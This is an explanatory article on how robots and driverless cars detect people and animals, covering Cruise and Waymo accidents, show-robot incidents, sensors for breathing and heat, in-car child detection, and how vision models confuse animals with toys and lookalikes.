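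The Cruise car had tracked the woman in clear view for more than half a minute. While she crossed its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. She then stopped in front of the Nissan in the next lane. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but the software didn't account for the possibility that the two might collide. It stopped tracking her continuously about a second after the Nissan hit her. The Cruise car could still have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, but it sped up slightly. It then braked for what its software registered as an unidentified obstacle that might be a vulnerable road user, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

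The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had wrongly registered a collision with the side of the car, so the car began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk after a crash. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

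According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent, which wrote one of the reports, blamed the dragging on three errors. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position. Correcting any of these errors might have helped. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that the car could have waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move. This simpler rule would have prevented the dragging despite all three errors. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

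Both the woman and KitKat were underneath a car, where its sensors had poor coverage. The evidence against Cruise's software is much stronger than the evidence in KitKat's case, because investigators had Cruise's data and could see that the software had tracked the woman and lost her before the car moved. Even so, regulators did not get a clear account at first. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the next day. In those meetings, Cruise relied on a video to show the dragging and did not point it out. In three of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

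A car can also drive on after hitting an animal. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* reports that another Waymo taxi hit a small dog about a month after KitKat's death. A passenger wrote on Reddit that the car carried on towards their home while his children cried and his wife screamed, and that he couldn't find out how to stop it. He thought a human driver might have hit the dog too, but was sure that one would have reacted differently to a bump followed by screams. Waymo later confirmed to The New York Times that the dog had died. Neither article reports whether the software detected the dog or registered the bump.

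### Detected too late to avoid

A system can recognise a person correctly and still hit them. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to Waymo, as reported in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the child stepped into the road from behind an SUV, and the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo told federal regulators that the child had minor injuries, and the regulators opened an investigation.

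Waymo argued that the accident showed the value of its system because, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph a car has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. But the 14 mph figure comes from the company's own model and covers only how quickly a driver would brake once the child appeared, not whether 17 mph was too fast for passing an SUV outside a school while parents were dropping off children. A cautious driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. If the car was going too fast, the fault was in planning, and better recognition would have helped very little.

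### A kick with no known cause

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and notes that it was performing near children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt but, according to NDTV, complained that staff were slow to react. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) puts the robot's weight at roughly 70 pounds.

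The cause of the accident is unknown, and there is no evidence that the robot detected the boy, misidentified him or was running any software to detect people. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick, and that people program the moves for such shows in advance. A robot playing back a fixed routine would kick the same way whether or not a child was in front of it. But the database also lists remote control among the systems that may have been involved, so a person may have been directing the robot. According to the subheading of Prada's article, engineers described the robot as working "as intended", but the article names no engineer and gives no source for the phrase.

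Other show robots have hit spectators. In March 2026, according to Complex, a dancing robot in Shaanxi province veered towards the crowd and allegedly struck a boy in the face, although it was performing inside a cordoned-off area. The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* reports that a month earlier, a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator in a Chengdu shopping mall and both fell over.

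### The comparison with human drivers

Many people responded to KitKat's death by pointing out, correctly, that human drivers kill far more animals in total. In the New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025), a spokeswoman for the city's animal control agency estimates that cars kill hundreds of animals there each year, although the city keeps no count. In one week the agency's cooler held 12 cats that had probably been hit by cars. Cummings agrees that human drivers hit pets "all the time". Human drivers also killed 43 people in San Francisco in 2024, while Waymo cars killed none.

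Total deaths can't show which kind of driver is safer, because human drivers cover many more miles. To use invented figures, if human drivers covered 49 of every 50 miles in the city and killed 500 animals a year, equally dangerous Waymo cars driving the remaining mile would kill about ten. So neither one or two well-publicised deaths nor a year without a human death shows whether Waymo cars are safer than human drivers.

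Waymo's cars had 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, according to a peer-reviewed paper by the company cited in The New York Times. Waymo told KTVU that its rate of injury-causing crashes was 11 times lower, which is nearly the same ratio. This is good evidence that the cars are safer for people overall, although it comes from the company. It is little help in judging the risk to cats, because a count of serious crashes would not normally include hitting a cat.

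A fair comparison of how often driverless taxis and human drivers kill animals would need deaths per mile on similar streets at similar times of day, with the same effort to find the bodies. That effort is hard to match because many drivers who hit a cat never report it and some never notice, while a driverless taxi records its surroundings but the company controls the footage. Elon Musk's remark that Waymo cars are "pet destroyers" isn't good evidence either. He made it while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night, Price (2026) reports in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*.

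The overall rate also doesn't show whether a particular accident was easy to prevent. For KitKat, the relevant comparison is with a human driver who had a cat in front of the car for several seconds and then saw a woman crouch to look for it. Brigman believes that such a driver would have stopped to ask. Some drivers would have been looking at their phones, but nobody has measured how many. A car can be safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that its maker ought to fix. The case for fixing it is stronger when about 1,000 cars run the same software, because one update can correct the fault in all of them.

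A household robot should be compared with a person doing the same task, by harm per basket emptied or bed made rather than per mile, in homes with pets or small children. The rare baskets that contain a cat should also be counted separately, since a robot could have an excellent average simply because most baskets hold only laundry.

### Types of failure and what carries over to homes

Several of these accidents involved more than one failure, so some appear more than once in the table. The sections "Choosing sensors: movement, warmth and breathing" and "Deciding what to do when the robot is unsure" describe the remedies in detail.

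| Type of failure | Accident | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has no means of recognising a person | Possibly South Korea and Xinjiang | Add a person detector that can stop the motion; until then, keep people out of reach or cut the power |
| A changed label erases the object's history | Tempe | Track the object whatever its label, and treat an unknown object as possibly alive |
| The system delays its response to avoid false alarms | Tempe | Slow down while checking |
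| The machine loses track of a being that is hidden | Cruise; probably KitKat | Keep the record until the robot has checked where the being went; add sensors for hidden spaces |
| The machine misinterprets or ignores contact | Cruise; possibly the dog | Stop after unexplained contact and ask a person before moving again |
| The machine ignores what bystanders do | KitKat | Treat alarm or searching as a reason to wait, and give bystanders a way to stop the machine |
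| The machine moves too fast for what might appear | Possibly Santa Monica | Slow down near places that could hide someone |
| A fixed routine runs without checking the space | Possibly Xinjiang | Check the whole reach of the movement, and stop if anyone enters it |

Some of these remedies are easier to apply to home robots than to cars. A car at 44 mph needs tens of metres to stop, and stopping in traffic can endanger the people behind it. A robot arm moving slowly over a laundry basket can stop within a few centimetres, and delaying the laundry does no harm. Acting before checking is therefore much harder to justify in a home robot than in a car.

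Other parts of the problem are harder for household robots than for driverless cars. A car can treat any contact with a person or an animal as a failure, but a household robot has to touch, lift and squeeze things to do its job, and a care robot may have to touch people. A rule to avoid every obstacle would have been enough to save the woman in Tempe, but a household robot can't rely on one and has to identify what it is holding. People and animals are also hidden more often in a home, under bedding, behind doors or beneath the robot's own arm.

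Stopping is not always safe. KQED reports that in November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out and stayed there until emergency workers lifted it off. Waymo said that he had opened the door while the car was still moving. Staying still was probably safer than driving off without knowing where the rest of him was, but it kept his foot trapped. A robot that freezes with a cat in its gripper would also keep the cat trapped, and a two-legged robot that cuts its power may fall on the person it was meant to protect.

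Homes also lack the investigators who made the Tempe and Cruise accidents informative. If a robot injures a cat in someone's bedroom, there may be no outside video and no public agency requesting the data. Unless the builder has made the robot record what it sensed, how it classified that and why it moved, nobody will be able to tell whether the robot failed to detect the cat, failed to keep the cat in memory or followed a bad rule.

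## Choosing sensors: movement, warmth and breathing

The taxi that killed KitKat had no sensors underneath, so no software could have detected him there. Builders of home robots therefore have to decide which signs of life the robot will detect before choosing a model to interpret them. Movement is the easiest sign to detect with an ordinary camera, and one early system used only movement.

### Movement alone

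*Discriminating Animate from Inanimate Visual Stimuli* (Scassellati, 2001) described a program for Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, that judged whether objects were animate by the paths they took. In each video frame, the program picked out up to five spots that stood out by colour or movement. It joined these spots across frames into paths, keeping several possible versions until later frames showed which was most likely. If an object went behind a sofa, the program could add placeholder points and continue the same path on the other side, which is a basic form of object permanence.

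Five rules then judged each path. Each rule gave a vote between −1 (inanimate) and +1 (animate), and a certainty between 0 and 1.

| Rule | What it checked | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Whether the path had fewer than three points, or less than a twentieth of the maximum length | 0, with full certainty |
| Static object | Total distance moved | Inanimate if very small |
| Straight line | How far the velocity strayed from its average | Inanimate if very little, animate if a lot |
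| Acceleration | How often the acceleration changed sign | Animate if more than once |
| Energy | Height and vertical speed | Animate if the object gained energy |

The energy rule was based on $E = \frac{1}{2}mv_y^2 + mgy$, where *m* is the object's mass, $v_y$ its vertical speed, *g* the strength of gravity and *y* its height in the image. A thrown ball slows as it rises and speeds up as it falls, so its total energy stays roughly constant. If the total rises, something must be supplying energy, and the rule relied on the assumption that the object itself was the source.

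To combine the rules, the program multiplied each vote by its certainty and used the product furthest from zero. If the straight-line rule voted −1 with a certainty of 0.4 and the acceleration rule voted +1 with a certainty of 0.7, the products would be −0.4 and +0.7, so the program would classify the object as animate. Scassellati also tried a plain average and a weighted average in which the static-object rule counted double, and got the same results on the recorded test paths.

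Thirty-two adults watched these 30 paths, each shown for about four seconds as a single dot on a black background. The program was right on 23 paths, or 77%, slightly better than the adults' average of about 73%. But a majority vote of the adults would have been right on 28, because their individual mistakes mostly cancelled out.

The program got all five pendulums wrong, although at least 69% of the adults recognised each one as inanimate. A pendulum's acceleration reverses on every swing, which the acceleration rule counted as a sign of life. The energy rule could make the same mistake because its formula leaves out horizontal speed. A pendulum has no vertical speed at the bottom of its swing, so the formula gives it the least energy there and it seems to gain energy as it rises. Scassellati thought the adults judged the pendulums inanimate because their motion was repetitive. A home robot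 shouldn't treat repetition as a sign that something is inanimate, because breathing is repetitive too.

The static-object rule is a much more serious problem for a home robot, because it would label a sleeping child inanimate. The rule also assigned more confidence to longer paths, so its confidence in that label would grow as the robot kept watching the motionless child. The test couldn't reveal this because the only two motionless things in it were objects. In one of Scassellati's example scenes, a person pushed a chair across the floor, and the program tracked the person's head and hand as nearly stationary while the chair moved. Scassellati was trying to give a robot basic social skills, not to protect anyone, and described such rules as only a quick first step.

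Later researchers replaced the hand-written rules with a classifier that learns from examples. Vignolo and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Biological Motion for Human–Robot Interaction*, built one for iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The classifier uses the two-thirds power law, which links speed to the sharpness of a curve in human movement. In the law's usual form, a hand's speed is proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius, so a hand moves half as fast around a curve eight times tighter, while a toy train need not slow down this way.

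The software measures how each part of the image shifts between frames and keeps the largest moving region. It then averages features such as speed and curvature over periods of up to two seconds. The training videos showed three people doing things like rolling dough and writing, along with moving objects such as a balloon and a toy train. On new videos of the same people and actions, the software was right 98% of the time. It still worked well when something hid part of the body, and even when the camera showed only a shadow, but it was less accurate when people walked or waved far away.

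Like Cog's program, this classifier can't detect a sleeping child, because the software first discards the parts of the image that hardly move. Its training videos also contained no animals. *Detecting Biological Locomotion in Video* describes uneven back-and-forth traces that many species leave when they walk, which would help detect a cat crossing the room but not one asleep in a basket.

Most robots now recognise people and animals by their appearance, using models trained on large collections of photographs. The section "What vision models recognise as living" covers how well these models work. Movement is still useful as a fast warning, for example when a toddler's hand comes out from behind a door and the rest of the child is out of the camera's view.

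### Heat, breathing, shape, sound and touch

A sleeping cat gives off heat, breathes, takes up space and weighs something, and a robot can measure all of these. The ranges below are rough figures for ordinary indoor equipment.

| Sensor | Typical range | What it misses | What fools it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Several metres | Tortoise at room temperature; body under a thick duvet | Warm laundry; a seat someone has just left |
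| Radar, for breathing | A few metres | Someone whose breathing has paused; a cat in a metal drum | Fan; curtain in a draught |
| Ordinary camera, for breathing | A few metres, in good light | Chest under loose bedding | Flickering light; moving shadows |
| Depth camera | About 0.3 to 5 metres | Kitten lying flat among clothes | Bunched-up duvet; doll |
| Microphone | Across a room for crying, under a metre for quiet breathing | Silent animal | Television; toy that cries |
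| Pressure and force sensors | Contact only | Kitten in a heavy load | Wet towels; hot-water bottle |

All surfaces emit infrared radiation, and warmer ones emit more. A thermal camera uses this radiation to map surface temperatures, so if a cat is under a towel, the camera measures the towel's temperature. The cat soon warms a thin towel, but a thick duvet may hide its heat completely. Thermal cameras also need a contrast with the background, as Al-Naji, Perera and colleagues point out in *Life Signs Detector Using a Drone in Disaster Zones* (2019), so they work poorly in warm surroundings. The cheap infrared sensors in burglar alarms respond mainly to changes, so they are poor at detecting anyone who lies still.

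Laundry fresh from the dryer may be hotter than a cat, so a single temperature reading can't tell them apart. Two readings several minutes apart work better, because laundry cools while a cat stays warm. But if the cat is lying in warm laundry, the robot may have to wait a long time for the difference to show.

Radar can detect breathing through bedding. It sends radio waves and compares them with their reflections. When a chest rises by a distance *d*, the round trip becomes 2*d* shorter, which shifts the phase of the reflected wave by $\Delta\varphi = 4\pi d/\lambda$, where λ is the wavelength. *RapidPD* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the chest movement of a person at rest as 5 to 12 mm. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 mm, so even the smallest of these movements shifts the phase by two full cycles. The software then looks for a shift that repeats at a plausible breathing rate.

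Most of a radar wave passes through clothes and duvets, but metal blocks it, so radar is little use for finding a cat inside a steel washing-machine drum. Radar's range is also short. *Victim Detection and Localization in Emergencies* reports a range of several metres for the low-power radars that rescuers use to find buried people.

There is good evidence that radar can monitor breathing from a fixed position near a bed. *Deep Learning-based Automated Diagnosis of Obstructive Sleep Apnea and Sleep Stage Classification* (2024) compared a radar-based device with sleep-laboratory equipment in 281 children. The two agreed closely on how often breathing was obstructed, with a correlation of 0.945, although the children also wore a blood-oxygen sensor. Parents in the room could interfere with the signal. Radar on a robot also moves with the robot's body. A one-millimetre shake changes the reflection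 as much as a one-millimetre movement of the chest, so the robot should stand still while it takes a reading.

In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly pauses or becomes shallow, and is often irregular afterwards. In *Accurate Radar-Based Detection of Sleep Apnea Using Overlapping Time-Interval Averaging*, Hasegawa, Okumura and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by analysing many overlapping stretches of the radar signal and averaging the results. They tested the method on seven patients. A robot that took one short reading during a pause could miss a living person.

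An ordinary camera can detect breathing too, if the chest is in view. Al-Naji and colleagues flew a drone with a sports camera 4 to 8 metres above eight adults and a mannequin lying on the ground. Software located the shoulders and hips and measured the average brightness of the upper torso, which changes slightly as the chest moves. Over 30 seconds, each recording of a person had 7 to 13 peaks in brightness, while the mannequin's had one or none. The system classified everyone correctly in four poses, including face down.

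The software found a torso on the mannequin as easily as on the people, so breathing, not body shape, separated them in this test. But one mannequin and eight healthy adults, filmed in daylight with little wind, are a small and easy sample. Nobody lay under a blanket, and the University of South Australia acknowledged in *World first study with drone cameras able to identify survivors* that the method needed more testing with partly hidden bodies. A stricter test would compare people who are breathing with people holding their breath, as Saitoh, Takahashi and colleagues (2021) did with 46 medical workers in *Real-time breath recognition by movies from a small drone*.

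Al-Naji and colleagues' system labels a body without regular chest movement "deceased". That would be dangerous in a home robot, because someone who has collapsed and stopped breathing needs help more urgently than anyone else in the house. The robot should treat breathing as proof of life, but it should never conclude that a human-shaped thing is an object because it isn't breathing.

Depth cameras measure the distance to each point in view, for example by timing reflected light. They can show that a heap of bedding is the length of a child, or that a basket is fuller than it was ten minutes ago. At close range, a good depth camera may also detect a chest rising, but with cheaper cameras the measurement error can be as large as the movement.

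Microphones work in the dark and around corners, and a cry or a miaow is strong evidence that a person or animal is nearby. Silence does little to rule one out, because sleeping cats are usually quiet and the robot's own motors can drown out soft sounds. According to *Detecting the Unseen*, rescuers have a similar problem with noise at earthquake sites. The paper also lists sensors for the chemicals that trapped people give off. In a home, such a sensor might show that a room is occupied, but air mixes too much for it to show which heap of clothes the cat is in.

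Touch is the last check a robot can make before harm occurs. The iCub robot has about 4,000 pressure receptors in its skin, according to *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026). With a light enough grip, a robot could feel that something in the laundry was firm, warm or pushing back. A basket 4 kg heavier than expected would also be a reason to look inside, but weight alone can't show whether an animal is there, because wet towels may weigh as much as a cat. The robot also has to touch gently enough that the check itself is harmless.

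### Finding a sleeping infant in a car

Car makers have worked harder on this problem than robot makers, because a parked car can become hot enough to kill a child. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, awards points for systems that detect a child left behind. Its *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) requires these systems to use direct sensing, which means detecting a heartbeat, breathing, movement or another sign of life. Indirect systems use clues such as whether someone opened a rear door before the journey, so they can remind a driver to look but can't tell whether a child is there.

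The car has to start its warning within 15 seconds of the driver locking it. If the child is still there, a stronger warning should follow within 90 seconds of the end of the first and repeat at least once a minute for 20 minutes. A car earns more points if it also cools the interior, unlocks the doors or contacts someone who can rescue the child. The system must be on by default. A driver can switch it off for one journey or for up to 30 days, after which it comes back on unless the driver confirms that it should stay off.

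Euro NCAP's *Child Presence Detection Evaluation* (2025) describes the hardest case. A newborn weighing about 4 kg sleeps in a rear-facing seat, under a blanket that reaches the shoulders, with a sunshade over the seat. The head and limbs stay still, so breathing is the only movement. At 30 breaths a minute, the newborn takes seven or eight breaths within the system's 15-second limit. A six-year-old, at 18 breaths a minute, takes only four or five, but they are larger.

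The test laboratory uses a dummy in place of the newborn. To stop car makers from tuning a system to the dummy, Euro NCAP also requires evidence from real children. If the system uses machine learning, the maker must disclose the ages and sizes of the children in its data, who must range from newborns to six-year-olds. The maker must also report interference from sources such as sunlight and radio waves.

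Euro NCAP concentrates on missed detections. All its listed laboratory sensing checks use a car with a person or a dummy inside, and none uses an empty car with a fan running. The checks don't include a dog either, because the protocol defines direct sensing as detecting a human.

When the German motoring association ADAC tested several in-car child-detection systems in August 2026, many failed in the hardest case, detecting sleeping infants, according to ADAC's *Achtung, Kind im Auto!*. n-tv's *ADAC testet Kinder-Warnsysteme* (2026) reports that the systems generally worked well except with newborns. So a home robot's builder can't assume that a sensor sold for detecting children will find a baby in a cot.

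Direct sensing is also far from universal. GlobalAutoRegs' *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles* reports that its share among newly rated cars rose from 12% in 2024 to 31% in 2025. All of these systems covered the rear seats, but only 40% also covered the front passenger seat. GlobalAutoRegs' *Children left in vehicles* (2026) describes a draft United Nations regulation for cars that covers both direct and indirect systems.

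Guo and colleagues found that Wi-Fi equipment could do a similar job to radar. Their system, RapidPD, measures how a living body disturbs the signal between antennas in a car. They tested it with an infant, six older children, adults, a dog and a cat. Using one second of data at a time, it detected 99.3% of the cases in which a person or animal was present, and raised a false alarm in 1.6% of the cases in which the car was empty. Accuracy was lowest for the cat, at 97%.

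These results are impressive, but the infant was a year old and weighed 9.5 kg, more than twice as much as Euro NCAP's newborn. The test included only one cat and one dog, so it is weak evidence about kittens or other small pets. A robot that took a reading every second would also get about one false alarm a minute from an empty basket, so it would need to wait for several readings to agree.

### Sensors for a home robot

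A sleeping infant is easier to detect in a parked car than in a home. The space is small, the sensor is fixed, and there are usually no curtains, televisions or other people moving about. The robot's one advantage is that it can walk up to the basket and look inside.

For the laundry basket, a reasonable minimum would be an ordinary camera, a depth camera, a short-range radar and force sensors in the arm. Many radars measure distance as well as movement, so the software can ignore a fan across the room. The robot should stop its arm, take readings for perhaps half a minute, then gently lift the towel and look underneath. A thermal camera is also useful, and can supply labels for training the ordinary camera (see "Training a robot to recognise living beings").

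Adding sensors helps only if they fail in different situations. A tortoise asleep in a pile of blankets is about as warm as the room, makes no sound and breathes too slowly and faintly for a radar to detect reliably. A thermal camera, a microphone and a radar could all miss it, so three negative readings would be poor evidence that the blankets were empty. The section "Deciding what to do when the robot is unsure" explains how to combine readings into a probability that accounts for these shared failures.

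Many pets carry an identification chip under the skin, and a reader in the robot's hand could detect it through a towel from a few centimetres away. This would work for a chipped tortoise as well as a cat, but it would miss babies and any animal without a chip.

### Surveillance and targeting

A sensor that can find an infant under a blanket can also find an adult who is hiding, so a soldier could use it to look for an enemy. Al-Naji and colleagues, one of whom was also affiliated with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, suggest that chest movement could help to locate "occluded or camouflaged subjects". UniSA lists combat search and rescue among the uses for the drone system. None of this shows that anyone has used the system to target people, and finding survivors is an excellent reason to build it.

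A sensor that helps a robot avoid people and animals can also help someone hunt for a particular person, such as a refugee hiding in a cellar. A common reply is that only protection needs a detector, since a robot can wreck a room without detecting what is in it but can't steer around a cat it hasn't found. This is a good argument for putting detectors in machines people will have at home anyway, but it doesn't apply to targeted harm, which requires finding the victim.

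In homes, surveillance is a more likely problem than targeting. Guo and colleagues note that engineers often prefer radar to cameras for privacy. A breathing radar doesn't record faces, but it can reveal whether anyone is at home, how many people are in the bedroom and when they fall asleep. The sleep studies show that it can also reveal a breathing disorder. An abusive partner or an insurer could learn a lot from such data.

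The robot needs much less information than its sensors collect. To handle the basket safely, it only has to detect whether something living may be within reach of its arm. The builder can have the robot process the readings on board, pass on only a warning, and delete the rest. The builder can also limit the radar's range to a metre or two and have it run only when the robot is about to move something. These limits are better built into the hardware where possible, because a software update could remove a limit that exists only in code. An outside auditor could check both kinds of limit.

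Some owners will want more, such as a robot that notices when an elderly parent has fallen in another room. That requires longer range and more frequent sensing, so the parent should be the one to agree to it, if they are able.

These safeguards would not stop an army from building its own detector. Leaving radars and thermal cameras out of home robots wouldn't either, because both are already widely available. It would also make the robots more dangerous to infants and pets. Rules on weapons and exports are better suited to dealing with military use.

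Deleting the readings conflicts with keeping a record for investigating accidents. One compromise is for the robot to keep only the last few minutes of readings and save them permanently only after an unexplained contact or an emergency stop. The household should then decide who can see the recording, unless someone has been seriously hurt and investigators need it.

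## What vision models recognise as living

A robot can photograph a cat in a laundry basket and still treat it as laundry if its vision model misidentifies the cat. Engineers usually start with an object detector, which can report only the classes on its list.

### Pets that are not on the list

Many detectors learn from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs with 80 classes. One class is for people and ten are for animals: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. There are no classes for hamsters, rabbits, tortoises or snakes, although these are much more likely than zebras to be found in a home. COCO also has a "teddy bear" class, grouped with household objects such as vases and scissors.

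The detector scores how well each part of the image matches each of the 80 classes, none of which is "some other animal". Suppose a hamster is sitting on a towel, and the robot protects only people and the ten listed kinds of animal. The scores below are invented, but each result is possible.

| Detector's output | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| No box, because every score is below the threshold | Handles the towel as if nothing were on it |
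| "Teddy bear, 0.52" | Treats the hamster as a toy and may pick it up |
| "Cat, 0.41" | Protects the hamster, although the label is wrong |

Standard training can make a detector more likely to miss animals outside its labelled categories. It penalises the detector for drawing a box around anything without a label, so if an unlabelled hamster appears in a training photograph, the detector learns to treat it as background. Lowering the confidence threshold won't reliably fix this, because training never rewarded the detector for giving hamsters a high score in any category.

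Some newer models let the engineer write the list of categories. One of the best known is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from pictures paired with text. It turns a picture and a phrase each into a series of numbers, called an embedding, and scores how well the phrase fits the picture by how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. The engineer can add hamsters to the list just by typing "a hamster".

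CLIP can look for hamsters if the engineer thinks to include them in its list of phrases. In its usual setup, it returns whichever phrase fits best, even if none fits well. If the engineer lists only "towel", "sock" and "shirt", CLIP will label a cat as one of the three.

A model may also struggle to recognise a hidden animal even when the right word is on its list. *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026) reports that CLIP and a related detector, OWL-ViT, do well on objects with clear boundaries and a helpful setting, but that even state-of-the-art detectors fail to find the animals people see in clouds. A cat half-buried in jumpers in a laundry basket also lacks a clear boundary and a setting that suggests an animal, so a robot might overlook the cat and hurt it.

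### The cow and the cow mug

Even a detector with a perfect list would have to tell animals from things that look like them. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, compared how people and neural networks do this. They used 27 images in nine sets of three. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

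Such a set can sensibly be sorted by animacy, which puts the cow mug with the mug because neither is alive, or by appearance, which puts it with the cow. Bracci and colleagues measured how similarly a person or a network treated each pair of images, then calculated how well the whole pattern correlated with each way of sorting. For human judgements, they asked volunteers to arrange the images on a screen by similarity, without specifying what kind. For the networks, they compared the output for each image in the final layer of VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, which had both learned to name 1,000 kinds of thing from about 1.2 million photographs.

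| | Correlation with animacy | Correlation with appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

The networks grouped the cow-shaped mug with the ordinary mug, although nobody had trained them to separate living things from objects. People mostly did the same, but the mug's resemblance to a cow also influenced them.

Unexpectedly, brain scans of 16 of the volunteers showed that activity in the part of the visual cortex that represents objects was more similar between a cow mug and a cow than between a cow mug and an ordinary mug. This was true even when the volunteers were asked in the scanner whether the image showed a living animal. Activity in this region grouped the images by appearance, although the same people grouped them mainly by what the things were when they made considered judgements.

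Timing helps explain how both can be true. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded people's electrical brain activity while they looked at similar images. The first response to a lookalike was very similar to the response to an animal. Activity reflecting that the lookalike was an object was weaker and came later. This fits the animacy perception experiments in which people reacted to an object as if it were alive, although they knew it wasn't.

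The networks' having learned to name things is a simpler explanation for their results than their being better than the brain at recognising life. A network trained to label a mug as a mug, whatever its decoration, would tend to ignore the cow. With only nine animals, the experiment also can't show how often a network would mistake a real animal for an object, which is the error that matters most for a robot.

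VGG-19 and GoogLeNet date from 2014. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, tried to find out what would make a network group lookalikes with animals, as the visual cortex does. They used 99 images and started from AlexNet, another early network. In turn, they tested versions that had learned:

- to separate animals from objects, without seeing any lookalikes
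- to recognise faces and bodies
- to rely on shape more than texture
- from categories chosen to match everyday life
- with added feedback connections, like those in the brain

All of these versions still grouped the lookalikes with ordinary objects. The result reversed only when the network was trained on lookalikes labelled as animals. So whether a network groups a toy cat with animals or with objects depends heavily on the labels in its training data, and a builder can't assume that it has learned a general distinction between living and non-living things.

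CLIP was the only ready-made network that, on average, placed the lookalikes exactly as far from the animals as from the objects. Duyck and colleagues also used a program that writes captions from CLIP's output. It accurately described the cow mug as a coffee cup "with a cow on it", but its caption for another lookalike, an ornament, was "A large owl is sitting on a table". A robot relying on that caption would mistake the ornament for a living animal.

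Some networks learn to separate living things from objects without labels. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained networks made up of 4, 8 or 16 smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sent each image to two of them. The training used 100,000 unlabelled photographs and rewarded a network for matching two altered copies of the same photograph. Most experts came to receive either mainly animals or mainly objects, and the same thing happened when the researchers repeated the training from different starting points.

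Tangtartharakul and Storrs then ran every image through every expert to find out which images each responded to most strongly. One expert that had seemed to specialise in deer responded most strongly to grainy, finely detailed images, whether or not they showed a deer. A network that separates animals from objects in a test may likewise be relying partly on a texture like fur, so it could mistake a fluffy towel for an animal or a tortoise for an object.

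### Toys, statues and faces in things

A more direct test is whether a model can tell real things from lookalikes. For *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) collected about 500 pictures of real things and 700 of lookalikes, including toys, statues and drawings. Twelve of the 16 categories were animals, such as cats, snakes and spiders. For each picture, they compared CLIP's scores for two phrases, one for the real thing and one for a lookalike.

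The best pair of phrases was "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat", with the category name changed as needed. Accuracy with this pair was 81%. With "A photo of a cat pareidolia" as the second phrase, it fell to 59%, barely above the roughly 58% from labelling every picture a lookalike.

Cohen and colleagues then found that CLIP's embeddings held more information than the phrases brought out. For each category *k*, they averaged the embeddings of the lookalikes and subtracted the average for the real things:

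$$d_k = \bar{e}_{\text{lookalike},k} - \bar{e}_{\text{real},k}$$

The result is a direction from real to fake for each category. The direction used to test a category was the average of the directions for all the others, so the one for cats came from dogs, snakes, cars and so on. A picture counted as a lookalike if its embedding pointed far enough in that direction. This method was right 88% of the time on its own and about 95% of the time when combined with a phrase.

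The success with left-out categories suggests that a builder could use the method for a kind of pet that wasn't in the training pictures. But Cohen and colleagues reported the best result from several settings, so accuracy on new pictures might be lower. Overall accuracy also gives the same weight to mistaking a toy cat for a living one as to missing a real cat.

Faces in objects, such as the one people see in an electrical socket, are another test. For *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) gathered 5,000 pictures of such faces and marked where each face was. They tested RetinaFace, a leading detector of human faces, on these pictures and measured its average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the faces and falls when it marks other things. A perfect detector scores 100%. The table gives the results for a smaller and a larger version of RetinaFace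 after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
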